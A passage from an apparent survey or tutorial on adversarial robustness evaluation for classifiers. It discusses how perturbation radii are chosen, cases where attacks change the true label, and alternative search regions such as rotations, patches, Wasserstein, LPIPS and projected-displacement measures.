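The figures are robust accuracies. In L∞, VGG-16 and ResNet-20 failed on every digital bubble but on none of the printed ones. The scanned noise differed from the noise the attacker had designed by a root-mean-square of 0.062, almost exactly the L∞ radius of 16/255 (about 0.063). In a digital test at that radius, the attacker controls each value far more precisely than printing and scanning allow.

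The scores near 50% are still a concern. Kamal and colleagues report that these scores often came from a classifier misreading all of the empty bubbles and none of the filled ones, and an attacker who prints blank ballots needs only the empty bubbles to be misread.

The conditions of use also determine what score is good enough. Mahmood and colleagues consider a two-candidate race with a margin of two percentage points, in which 12% of voters leave the race blank. The attacker puts noise on every ballot, and the noise works one time in ten, so robust accuracy is 90%. Some blank ballots become votes for the trailing candidate. Some votes for the leader become invalid, because the machine detects two filled bubbles and three in ten of the affected voters submit the ballot anyway. Together, these changes shift the margin by about 2.5 points, enough to reverse the result.

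In *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026) had measurements to guide their choice of region size. Their classifier helps operators at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator at CERN, align crystals that steer stray particles out of the beam. Its input is a pair of signals from two radiation sensors instead of a picture, but the definition of robustness is the same.

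Noise in these signals has two main sources. Changes in the beam affect both sensors at once, while the electronics of each sensor add noise independently. Fink and colleagues therefore allow a perturbation with two parts:

change at time t in sensor c = σ_c × (0.10 × u_t + 0.02 × v_t,c),

where σ_c is the standard deviation of that sensor's signal and the attacker can choose every u and v between −1 and 1. The sensors share u but not v. The limits of 0.10 and 0.02 come from an analysis of noise in normal recordings, and Fink and colleagues regard them as a cautious upper bound. An L∞ ball of radius 0.12 would allow one sensor to rise by 0.12 while the other fell by 0.12. In their region, the two scaled changes can never differ by more than 0.04.

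Normalisation is a further complication. Before the classifier receives a signal, the software subtracts the signal's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so that every signal has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose a very short signal becomes (−1, 1, −1, 1). An attack that works directly on these numbers might raise the last one to 1.1, which is within a small L∞ ball. But the mean is now 0.025, and no sensor reading could produce this input, because normalisation would have brought the mean back to 0. Fink and colleagues prove that every L∞ ball around a normalised signal contains such impossible inputs, however small its radius. The software also pads short recordings with zeros, which an attacker can't change either.

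Standard attack programs ignore the separate limits, the normalisation and the added zeros unless the tester builds them in. On 296 test signals, the classifier had a clean accuracy of 93.9% and a robust accuracy of 79.4% over the region based on sensor noise. With a single limit of 0.12 in place of the two separate limits, robust accuracy was 66.9%. When the attack also ignored the normalisation and the added zeros, the measured robust accuracy was only 9.5%. An engineer who trusted that figure would have rejected a fairly robust classifier. The same problem can affect image classifiers whose software adjusts the brightness or contrast of each picture separately.

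The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) also starts from the conditions of use. It covers assessing neural networks with formal methods, which use mathematical proof instead of trial attacks. Whoever sets the region must describe the network's operating domain, using attributes of its environment, and bound that domain so that a proof can cover it. The standard doesn't prescribe a radius. For a ballot reader, the attributes might include the paper, the printer and the scanner's resolution, none of which is described by a radius copied from a CIFAR-10 paper.

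### Comparing the radii

| Basis for the radius | Inputs | L∞ radius |
|---|---|---|
| Custom | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 |
| Custom | ImageNet | 4/255 |
| Most viewers miss the noise, after seeing examples | Bird photographs | 2/255 |
| Viewers rarely pick the altered picture of a pair | Face photographs | 4/255 |
| Panel of experts sees no noise | Printed ballot bubbles | 16/255 |
| Half the distance between the closest classes | CIFAR-10 | up to 27/255 |
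| Half the distance between the closest classes | Restricted ImageNet | up to 23/255 |
| Measured sensor noise | Collimator signals | 0.12 standard deviations, with further limits |

The largest pixel radius here is more than thirteen times the smallest, partly because the methods set different kinds of limit. A tester can reuse the original label if the changes are too small to see. Perfect robust accuracy is impossible if the radius is more than half the distance between the classes. For radii between these two limits, the tester has to check whether people would still give the altered pictures their original labels. Limits based on operating conditions can be any size, since they depend on what an attacker or a faulty sensor can do.

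The choice of a radius from this wide range can decide which classifier looks better, because robustness curves can cross. Redgrave and Czajka compared ordinary adversarial training with their own version, which leaves the most informative pixels of each training picture unaltered. They used each method to train CIFAR-10 networks of the same design at a radius of 8/255, then attacked the networks at four radii.

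| L∞ radius of the attack | Ordinary adversarial training | Redgrave and Czajka's version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean accuracy) | 83.9% | 86.1% |
| 1/255 | 80.1% | 81.3% |
| 2/255 | 76.0% | 75.7% |
| 4/255 | 66.3% | 63.0% |
| 8/255 | 45.5% | 36.5% |

At the customary radius, the new method scores nine points lower than the method it is compared with. It scores about one point higher at a radius of 1/255, where participants in the bird study almost always missed the changes. Someone worried about invisible tampering could therefore reasonably prefer the new method's network, even though a leaderboard would rank it lower.

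Even a carefully measured radius is uncertain, because conditions change and measurements can be wrong. Fink and colleagues repeated their test with both noise limits halved, then with both doubled. Halving them raised the collimator classifier's robust accuracy from 79.4% to 87.2%, and doubling them lowered it to 39.2%. After further training on attacked signals, the classifier scored 86.2% at the measured limits and 57.8% at twice those limits, so even the retrained classifier would be much less reliable if the sensors were noisier than the recordings suggested.

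## When the right answer changes inside the region

The bounded test gives every picture in the region the test point's label, but an attacker may be able to stay inside the region and still turn a 3 into something people read as a 5. Sharif and colleagues showed that people give some altered pictures a different label at radii well above the usual ones. Other studies have found such changes at the usual radii too, often for MNIST and less often for CIFAR-10.

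### Two opposite errors

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways a classifier can go wrong inside a region. O(x) is the true label of x, which in practice means the label that a group of people agree on. Suppose the classifier f labels the test point x correctly, and x′ is another picture in the region.

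- Sensitivity error: f(x′) ≠ f(x), although O(x′) = O(x).
- Invariance error: f(x′) = f(x), although O(x′) ≠ O(x) and x′ still clearly belongs to some class.

The bounded test looks only at whether the answer changes, so it can mark a picture wrongly whenever the true label changes.

| | Classifier keeps its answer | Classifier changes its answer |
|---|---|---|
| True label stays the same | Right, and counted as right | Sensitivity error, and counted as an error |
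| True label changes | Invariance error, but counted as right | Possibly right, but counted as an error |

The classifier that answers "frog" to everything makes no sensitivity errors, but it makes an invariance error wherever the region around a picture of a frog contains a picture of another class. The same five researchers (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues) used a constant classifier like this in an earlier paper, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), to argue that accuracy and sensitivity are not enough to describe a classifier.

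They also show how a single flaw can cause both errors. In their artificial task, each input has 500 coordinates and lies on one of two spheres centered at the origin, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier predicts which sphere the input is on from the input's length, but it leaves out ten of the coordinates when computing that length. For a typical input, those ten account for only 2% of the squared length, so the classifier is almost always right.

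An attacker who starts on the inner sphere can stretch the ten ignored coordinates, leaving the other 490 unchanged, until the point lies on the outer sphere. This takes an L2 change of about 0.70 for a typical point, and the classifier still labels the point "inner". An attacker who starts on the outer sphere can shrink the 490 coordinates and stretch the ten, keeping the point on the outer sphere, until the classifier's label changes to "inner". A tester who looked only for sensitivity errors around points on the inner sphere would find no errors.

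### No distance follows the true label exactly

Let ε*(x) be the distance from x to the nearest picture with a different true label. If the radius is larger than ε*(x), any classifier that passes the test at x makes an invariance error, because it gives that picture the same label as x. If the radius is smaller, every picture in the region has the same true label as x, but the region may leave out many larger perturbations that also preserve the label, and the classifier can still fail on those.

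In photographs, a perturbation that changes the right answer can be the same size as one that doesn't. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, using a perturbation of L2 size 19. Random noise of that size leaves the goldfinch easy to recognise. The same problem arises for any photograph of a small object, because covering the object changes few pixels.

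One might hope to fix this with a better distance, which would put the noisy goldfinch close to the original and the pineapple far away. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the true label if, for every picture x, all pictures with the same true label as x are closer to it than any picture with a different one. They prove that building an aligned distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. The proof turns each into the other:

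1. Given an aligned distance, store one correctly labelled picture from each class. To classify a new picture, return the label of the nearest stored one. If the new picture shows a cat, alignment guarantees that the stored cat is nearer than the stored dog or truck, so the answer is always right. For CIFAR-10, ten stored pictures would be enough.
2. Given a perfect classifier, let the distance between two pictures be 0 if it gives them the same label and 1 if it doesn't. Pictures of the same class are then always closer than pictures of different classes.

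Alignment is very demanding. Among images, a black cat in a tree would have to be closer to a white cat on a sofa than a white dog on the same sofa is. A tester needs only a region around each test point in which the label stays the same, and a small enough norm ball provides that. The lemma rules out an easy way to draw a region that includes every label-preserving change and nothing else.

### Digits that people relabel

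Tramèr and colleagues looked for label changes on MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which networks had become robust in large norm balls. Many researchers considered it nearly solved.

Their L0 attack starts from a test digit and finds the training digit from another class that differs from it in the fewest pixels. It may first rotate each training digit by up to 20 degrees, shift it by up to six pixels, slant it by up to 20% and resize it by up to 50%, since these changes rarely affect how people read a digit. The attack then groups the pixels that differ substantially into clusters and copies some of the clusters into the test digit. It chooses which clusters to copy by using an image generator to score how plausible each resulting image is as a digit. The successful images differed from the original test digits in 26 of the 784 pixels on average.

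The L∞ attack is simpler. It picks a class that the digit could plausibly turn into (such as a 7 or a 4 for a 1), finds a close match in that class, and moves each pixel towards the match by at most ε. One of the researchers also altered 50 randomly chosen digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the ε limit.

Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of people agreed on a new label.

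| Alteration | Share of digits that people relabelled |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| L0, automated | 55% |
| L∞ radius 0.3, automated | 21% |
| L∞ radius 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L∞ radius 0.4, automated | 37% |
| L∞ radius 0.4, by hand | 88% |

A classifier that agreed with people about every picture would fail the bounded test on each of the relabelled digits. On these figures, its robust accuracy could be at most about 74% at the usual radius of 0.3, and about 12% at 0.4. A higher score is evidence that a classifier disagrees with people about some pictures, and an adversarially trained network scored 92% at 0.3.

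The clearest case is a network that Huan Zhang and colleagues certified in 2019. They proved that, for 87% of MNIST test digits, it gives the test label throughout the L∞ ball of radius 0.4. When Tramèr and colleagues ran it on their 100 automated examples at that radius, it gave the original label for 96% of them but agreed with people on only about 60% (they report both 60% and 63%). It agreed with people on 12% of the hand-made examples. The proof is correct, but it doesn't show that the original label is still right everywhere in the ball.

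An ordinary network matched people's labels on 33% of the relabelled digits at radius 0.3, while the network adversarially trained at that radius matched none. This comparison used few digits, because only about a fifth of the automated examples at 0.3 succeeded. But the ordinary network also did better at 0.4, by 51% to 16%, and agreement with people's labels fell as Tramèr and colleagues trained networks at larger radii.

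The harm also extended beyond the training radius, unlike the benefit. Training at a radius of 0.3 gave a robust accuracy of 92% at 0.3 but only 7% at 0.4. A network trained at just 0.2 did worse than an ordinary one on digits relabelled at 0.3 or more.

These results undercut the usual defence of large radii for MNIST, which is that rounding each pixel to black or white undoes the perturbation. Jacobsen and colleagues examine a classifier that rounds pixels this way. If someone adds grey strokes to the black background of a 1, people may read the strokes as ink and see a 4, but rounding erases them, so the network receives the same input for both pictures.

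### How a classifier can be too robust

These networks get about 99% of ordinary digits right, even though they ignore strokes people can read. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this accuracy to how tidy the dataset is. MNIST digits are centred, upright and nearly black and white, so a network can rely on cues that don't work for every digit a person could read. For instance, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in MNIST, and an L∞ perturbation of 0.4 hardly changes that number.

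In one artificial example, each input has a feature x₁, equal to +1/2 or −1/2, whose sign is the true label. A second feature, x₂, is +1 or −1 and has the same sign as x₁ in 95% of the data. A classifier that predicts the label from the sign of x₂ alone is right 95% of the time, and no L∞ perturbation smaller than 1 can change its prediction. It therefore has a robust accuracy of 95% at a radius of 0.99. But changing x₁ by slightly more than 0.5 can reverse its sign, and therefore the true label, without changing the classifier's prediction.

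If developers know that a cue like x₂ is irrelevant, they can vary it at random in the training data so that the network can't rely on it. Tramèr and colleagues tried this on MNIST by rotating and shifting the training digits before attacking them. This made high robust accuracy at large radii harder to reach. The networks agreed with people more often on the relabelled digits, but those trained at large radii still agreed less often than an ordinary network.

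### The CIFAR-10 ceiling

The usual radius for CIFAR-10 is much smaller, and researchers have often assumed that it is too small to change the correct label. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, state that attacks within 8/255 are imperceptible and leave the label unchanged. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found otherwise while investigating why robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still so far below clean accuracy.

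They first asked whether larger networks and more data would close the gap. They adversarially trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million computer-generated pictures, then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from the scale of training. For training pictures as good as real ones, the formula is

loss = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23 + 0.48,

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, but the 0.48 remains. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a line that converts loss to accuracy under attack:

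accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss.

A loss of 0.48 corresponds to about 90%, their predicted ceiling for networks of unlimited size with unlimited data. Even approaching it would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations with the methods they studied. The ceiling is an extrapolation far beyond any network they trained, and it depends on the form of the equation. A second formula they fitted leaves a loss of 0.52, which corresponds to about 87% on the same line.

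To find what might cause a ceiling, they examined the failures of their best network, which had a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. A standard set of attacks had fooled it on 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures. Three people and GPT-4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, labelled the attacked versions of these pictures and marked each answer as high or low confidence.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked picture as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 pictures were invalid. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most raters gave the same wrong label as the network, such as "bird" for a picture that originally showed a cat. The rest had become too unclear to label.

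On average, the three people correctly labeled about 64% of the 2,629 attacked pictures. Assuming they would have labeled the other 7,371 correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling for networks. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that perfect robustness on this benchmark is impossible because the attacks create pictures that no longer fit their labels.

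The human figure of 90.46% is uncertain. All three raters belonged to the research team, and nobody checked the assumption that people would get the other 7,371 pictures right. If people got 98% of those right, the estimate would fall to about 89%. The attacks also targeted the network, not the raters, so the figure doesn't measure how well people would withstand attacks aimed at them.

The attack caused only some of the raters' mistakes, because many CIFAR-10 pictures are hard to recognise at 32 by 32 pixels even when unaltered. The raters did about 25 percentage points better on the unaltered versions of the same 2,629 pictures, which means they still got roughly a tenth of those wrong. On that basis, the attack explains about 6.6 of the 9.5 points by which the estimate falls short of 100%.

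Invalid pictures alone don't prevent a network from scoring above 90%, although the match between the two 90% figures suggests a limit there. A network can score above the human level by keeping the original label after people have changed theirs, as the certified MNIST network did. Training pictures of different CIFAR-10 classes are also far enough apart for a classifier to keep each picture's label throughout a ball of radius 8/255 around it. The human study is good evidence that some of the network's "errors" are reasonable answers, but weaker evidence that no network can pass 90%.

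### When attacks on networks also mislead people

Attacks on ordinary networks rarely change what people see, but attacks on robust networks often do if the perturbation is large enough. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed 119 people attacked photographs for a fifth of a second each and asked them to assign each one to one of nine animal classes.

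Gaziv and colleagues made perturbations of L2 size 30 with an ordinary network, and these had almost no effect on people's answers. Perturbations of the same size made with a network adversarially trained at an L2 radius of 3 changed about 90% of people's answers. When the attack aimed for a particular class, people chose that class 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. The effect was much the same at viewing times from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds, so brief viewing doesn't seem to explain it.

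An L2 size of 30 is small compared with the typical distance of 130 between two ImageNet photographs, but it is ten times the radius used in training. Attacks aimed at a particular class needed a size of about 9 before people chose that class 10% of the time. No perturbation in the usual ImageNet L∞ ball of radius 4/255 has an L2 size above 6.1, so these results give little reason to think that labels often change inside that ball.

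The label of a small picture can change within the usual limits. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) attacked a classifier that combines answers from several resolutions, using CIFAR-100 pictures and an L∞ radius of 8/255. One attack changed the classifier's answer from "house" to "road", and another changed it from "sea" to "mountain". When Fort showed the two pictures at a lecture, most of the audience made the same mistakes. This is only an anecdote, since Fort chose the pictures and gave the audience a short list of possible answers. But it agrees with the CIFAR-10 study, in which the misleading pictures also came from an attack on an unusually robust classifier.

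In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether robust networks and people are coming to draw the line between classes in the same places. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each designed so that two robust ImageNet networks would label it differently, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels.

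The four networks used to make the pictures agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The average had to be 50%, because exactly one network of each pair can match any given answer, so these figures show only that people didn't consistently side with any one network. Seventeen other robust networks, which had no part in making the pictures, give a fairer comparison. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people more often.

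The pictures in this experiment lie outside the norm balls used for training, so the disagreements don't contradict the networks' robustness scores. But they make it risky to use a robust network instead of human judgement to decide which altered pictures have changed class.

### Possible remedies

The simplest remedy is a smaller radius, which makes label changes rarer but also excludes some perturbations that leave the label unchanged. Some pictures also need a smaller radius than others. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other, so a single radius may not suit every pair of classes. Addepalli and colleagues report that a picture's contrast also affects whether an attack of a given size can change its label. A tester could set a separate radius for each picture, but this would make results harder to compare.

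Another option is to keep the radius and discard the invalid pictures. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed the 727 test points from the benchmark, their network's score rose from 73.71% to 79.49% (7,371 of 9,273), and the estimated human score rose from 90.46% to 96.46%.

The higher score may overstate the network's robustness. When an attack produces an invalid picture, the same region may still contain another picture that fits the original label and that the network misclassifies. The network's score on the original 10,000 test points would stay at 73.71% if that were true for all 727 points, and would be 80.98% if it were true for none. Discarding pictures also doesn't address invariance errors, where the network's answer should have changed but didn't, because the raters looked only at pictures that had changed the answer.

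A more thorough remedy is to make the attack preserve the label. Addepalli and colleagues wanted to train CIFAR-10 networks at 16/255, where some attacked pictures keep their label and others don't. Ordinary adversarial training works badly at this radius because it can require a network to label a picture "frog" even after the attack has made it look partly like a deer. In their comparison, raising the training radius from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered one method's clean accuracy from 81.1% to 64.9%.

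Their attack therefore looks for a picture with a high loss but subtracts a penalty for looking different from the original:

maximise [loss at x′ − λ × perceptual distance between x and x′].

The perceptual distance compares how a neural network represents the two pictures internally, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Addepalli and colleagues choose the smallest λ that leaves most pictures' labels unchanged. In alternate training steps, they use attacks without the penalty. These attacks may change the label, so the network's answer is allowed to move partway towards the new class. Networks trained this way outperformed earlier methods at both 16/255 and 8/255.

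When Addepalli and colleagues computed the perceptual distance with an ordinary network, it failed to separate pictures that had kept their label from those that had not. An adversarially trained network separated them well, but the attack then relies on one robust network to help train or test another. This illustrates the lemma in practice, since computing a distance that reflects whether the label has changed requires much of the knowledge a good classifier would have.

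Attacks that aren't confined to a norm ball can also change the right answer. In *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026) add a second, less prominent object to the picture and make most of the changes there, so that the main subject stays recognisable. But if the network names the added object instead of the main subject, its answer is less obviously wrong.

Testers can also ask people to label a sample of the attacked pictures. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes a test in which six people labelled photographs covered with geometric masks, choosing among ten classes with no time limit. Their average accuracy was above 93% at every level of difficulty, so the masks had left most of the photographs recognisable. For a fixed set of masks, one such check may be enough. Attacks that follow a network's gradient need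 new checks as networks become more robust, because the same attack at the same radius can then mislead more people.

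## Regions that are not norm balls

A small norm ball leaves out many changes that people would ignore, such as a slight turn of the camera or a sticker on a road sign. Testers can include such changes directly in the search region. For each new region, the practical questions are whether the original label stays correct throughout it, how an attack can search it, and whether a proof could cover it.

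### Rotations and shifts

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, describe a region with three numbers, an angle θ and two shifts a and b. The pixel at position (u, v), measured from the centre of the picture, moves to

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + a

v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + b.

Engstrom and colleagues let the attacker rotate an image by up to 30 degrees either way and shift it by about 10% of its size in each direction. They chose these limits to keep the images looking similar. The largest shift is three pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 24 for 299-by-299 ImageNet images. Black pixels fill any gaps at the edges. Most labels should stay correct, since a 6 has to turn by 180 degrees to become a 9, although part of an object near the edge can leave the frame.

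Rotating and shifting an image involves only three numbers, an angle and two shifts, so a tester can try a grid of values. Engstrom and colleagues used 31 angles and five shifts along each axis, or 775 images per test point.

| Accuracy of ordinary networks | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random change | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
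| Gradient search, 200 steps | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of ten random changes | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Worst on the grid | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

Random noise in a small norm ball almost never causes an error, but a single random rotation and shift lowers the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by 32 points. Following the gradient usually works well in a norm ball, but here ten random guesses found more errors than 200 gradient steps. The loss has many low peaks and flat stretches as the angle and shifts vary, and a gradient search gets stuck on them. Cropping doesn't explain the errors. With a black border added so that nothing left the frame, networks trained on the bordered pictures still had an accuracy on the grid of only 6.6% for CIFAR-10 and 15.4% for ImageNet.

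A grid can miss errors that lie between its points, so passing the grid test doesn't prove that the region contains none. A tester can, however, check every shift by whole pixels. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give only 49 pictures.

Newer networks can fail even when an image shifts by one pixel. *Lost in Translation* (2024) reports that DINOv2, a large vision model and the most accurate one in the comparison, was robust to one-pixel shifts on fewer than 63% of pictures. Another network was guaranteed to be unaffected by cyclic shifts, in which pixels leaving one edge return at the opposite edge. The guarantee was sound, but it did not cover the shifts that occur when a real camera moves and new scenery enters the frame, and the network was far from robust to those.

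### Patches and stickers

A patch attack replaces one part of the picture and leaves the rest alone:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p,

where the mask m is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and p is the patch's content. Attackers can make physical versions. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, list earlier attacks that used graffiti on traffic signs and a barely noticeable film on a camera.

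A 5 by 5 patch on a CIFAR-10 picture can go in 28 × 28 = 784 positions, and it can set 75 of the picture's 3,072 values freely. A program can try every position, but it has to search for the patch's pixel values. The label usually stays correct if the patch covers only background, but a patch over a small object can hide what the label refers to. A tester therefore has to limit the patch's position as well as its size, or check the results by eye.

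For a linear classifier, robustness to patches can be proved in one line. In the earlier example, the weights are ±0.02 and the score is 1. If every pixel value is 0.5, a patch can change each value it covers by at most 0.5, which lowers the score by at most 0.01. A 5 by 5 patch covers 75 values and can lower the score by at most 0.75, so the classifier is robust to every such patch. A 6 by 6 patch covers 108 values and can lower the score by 1.08, which is enough to flip the answer wherever the patch is. A proof for a neural network has to cover all 784 positions without such a formula.

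### Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance treats brightness as a material, like sand, and measures the least work needed to rearrange one picture into another:

W(x, x′) = minimum of Σ (amount moved from pixel i to pixel j) × (distance from i to j).

Wasserstein distance requires both pictures to have the same total brightness, usually scaled to 1. The striped picture described earlier is as far as possible from its shifted copy in L2, but the Wasserstein distance between them is only 1, because each white stripe moves by one pixel. *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (2020) reports that Wasserstein distance grows roughly in proportion to the strength of several common image changes, while L2 distance does not.

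Two images can be close under this measure and still have different labels. Moving all of a digit's ink by half a pixel gives a distance of 0.5, and so does moving 5% of the ink by ten pixels, which might open or close a loop and change the digit.

Searching a Wasserstein ball is slow because a full plan for moving brightness between the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit has 614,656 entries. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (2019) introduced a faster, approximate way to return a picture to the ball after each attack step, by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of the plan. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020) checked the results with an exact method at radii of 0.5 and 1.0, and found that the pictures were much closer to the original than the radius required. The attack therefore left much of the ball unsearched and made classifiers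 look more robust than they were.

### Perceptual distance

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, would ideally allow every change that people can't see. Since no formula describes human vision, they use LPIPS, a distance that compares how a neural network responds to two pictures:

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂,

where φ(x) lists the outputs of the network's layers, scaled so that no layer dominates because of its size. The region contains every picture with d(x, x′) ≤ ε. It leaves out most patches, which people can see even when the label survives.

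To test the LPIPS distance, Laidlaw and colleagues showed people an original and an attacked picture for one second each, with a quarter-second gap, and asked whether the two were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers, covering seven kinds of attack at three strengths. The average LPIPS distance for an attack correlated closely with how often people noticed it (r = 0.94). This supports using LPIPS to compare kinds of attack, but an average can hide individual pictures for which LPIPS poorly predicts whether people notice the change.

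The region has an irregular shape, so attacks can't easily project onto it. The strongest attack instead maximises

loss at x′ − λ × max(0, d(x, x′) − ε),

which penalises a picture only once it has left the region. This attack cut the accuracy of the most robust ImageNet-100 network, trained on 100 of ImageNet's classes, to 2.4%. The network had been trained for this kind of region, so the result shows how far training still was from making networks robust there.

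### Regions learned from examples

For fog or changing light, Wong and Kolter let a program learn the region from pairs of pictures, one a changed version of the other. They train a generator g that takes a picture x and a list of numbers z and produces a changed version of x. The region is

S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖₂ ≤ ε}.

An attacker can then search a norm ball of z values with standard methods. Wong and Kolter trained a generator on CIFAR-10 pictures with 12 kinds of blur, weather and digital damage. They set the ball's radius ε to 10.2, large enough to cover three-quarters of the z values that the generator's companion network assigned to damaged pictures. Robust accuracy in this region was 10.1% for an ordinary network and 55.6% for one adversarially trained there.

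Wong and Kolter check that the region contains a close match for each real change, and report an average error of 0.005. If this is a mean squared difference, a typical pixel value was off by about 18 steps on the 0–255 scale, more than the usual L∞ radius allows. The check also can't detect unwanted pictures, since a region containing every possible picture would pass it with no error. Someone still has to look at what the generator produces to see whether the labels are still correct. Certificates are possible with this method, but they cover only what the generator can produce, not every foggy picture a camera might take.

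### Scoring a perturbation by its direction

Neural perceptual distances are themselves open to attack, as Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, point out. Their alternative, projected displacement, needs only labelled training pictures. It measures how far a perturbation moves the test point towards pictures of other classes:

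1. Pick 50 varied training pictures from each class.
2. Draw an arrow from the test point x to each picked picture x̃ that has a different label, and scale the arrow to length 1. The result, u = (x̃ − x)/‖x̃ − x‖₂, is an unsafe direction, because going far enough along it changes the label. With 1,000 ImageNet classes, each test point has 999 × 50 = 49,950 unsafe directions.
3. Measure how far the perturbation r goes along each unsafe direction, counting any movement away from x̃ as zero.
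4. Divide each result by half the distance from x to x̃, and take the largest value as the score.

In symbols,

score(r) = max over x̃ of [ max(r · u, 0) / (½‖x̃ − x‖₂) ].

Suppose images have just two pixel values, and the only image selected from another class is at (4, 0) relative to the test point. A perturbation of (1, 0) scores 1/2, and (3, 0) scores 3/2. A perturbation of (0, 10) is larger but scores zero, because it is perpendicular to the direction from the test point to the selected image.

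A score of 1 means that the perturbation has reached the flat surface halfway between x and some picked picture. The region of scores up to 1 therefore contains exactly those pictures that are at least as close to x, in L2, as to any picked picture of another class. Because flat surfaces bound this region, it is convex (the straight line between any two of its points stays inside), and an attack can return to it by scaling the perturbation down.

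Large random noise can count as safe because it mostly cancels out along any fixed direction. In an image with 150,528 values, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 has an L2 size of about 78 but moves the image only about 0.2 along a typical unsafe direction. The image would have to move about 65 to reach a score of 1 if x̃ is at the typical ImageNet distance of 130. Blur can have a large L∞ size because it can greatly change pixels beside sharp edges, but it preserves the broad areas of light and colour that account for much of the distance between photographs.

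In an example from Muthukumar and colleagues, four perturbations of a photograph of a rose hip all have an L∞ size of 240/255. Gaussian noise scored 0.82, stronger colours 0.38, motion blur 1.30, and a change into a picture of another class 3.16. The noise scored far higher than the calculation above suggests, probably because pixel values have to stay between 0 and 1. Noise can only lighten black pixels and darken white ones, which pushes the picture towards grey. The motion blur left the fruit recognisable but scored above 1, so a region with a limit of 1 would exclude it.

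Muthukumar and colleagues then applied 30 kinds of image damage, all of which they count as preserving the label, at five strengths each to 5,000 ImageNet pictures. For comparison, they measured the differences between pairs of pictures from different classes, which certainly alter the label. No L∞ limit separated the two groups, because much of the damage was as large as a change of class. A projected-displacement limit of 1 excluded the changes of class and admitted most of the damage, although severe snow, frost and fog scored well above 1 on average. DreamSim, a perceptual distance fine-tuned on human judgements, did about as well.

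The measure can miss label changes that are harder to detect than the replacement of a whole picture. Tramèr and colleagues turned a goldfinch into a pineapple with a perturbation of L2 size only 19. If the nearest selected picture of another class is 130 away, no perturbation of that size can score above 0.3, so the pineapple would count as safe. The measure can also reject harmless changes. In the shifted-stripes example, every other picture is at least as close to the shifted version as the original is, so the shift would score at least 1.

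An exact version of the measure would avoid the first problem. It replaces half the distance to x̃ with the true distance at which the label changes along each unsafe direction, and Muthukumar and colleagues prove that a perfect classifier is robust up to a score of 1. But it requires the true label of every picture, the same obstacle as in Tramèr and colleagues' lemma.

Muthukumar and colleagues also tested six networks from the RobustBench leaderboard. They attacked each in an L∞ ball of radius 16/255, then scaled the perturbations down until their projected-displacement scores were at most 16/255.

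| Network | L∞ limit only | Both limits |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 25% | 32% |
| Swin-B | 12% | 21% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 10% | 19% |
| ConvNeXt-B-ConvStem | 9% | 19% |
| ViT-S-ConvStem | 5% | 13% |
| XCiT-L12 | 4% | 17% |

XCiT-L12 overtakes ViT-S-ConvStem, so the second limit affects the ranking. Muthukumar and colleagues take the higher scores as a sign that the limit removes unsafe changes, but any extra limit, sensible or not, can only raise true robust accuracy. The scores may also be too high because the attack searched the L∞ ball instead of the smaller region. The score limit of 16/255, or about 0.06, is far below the limit of 1 that admits blur and noise, so these results don't measure robustness in that larger region.

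### Pictures without a starting image

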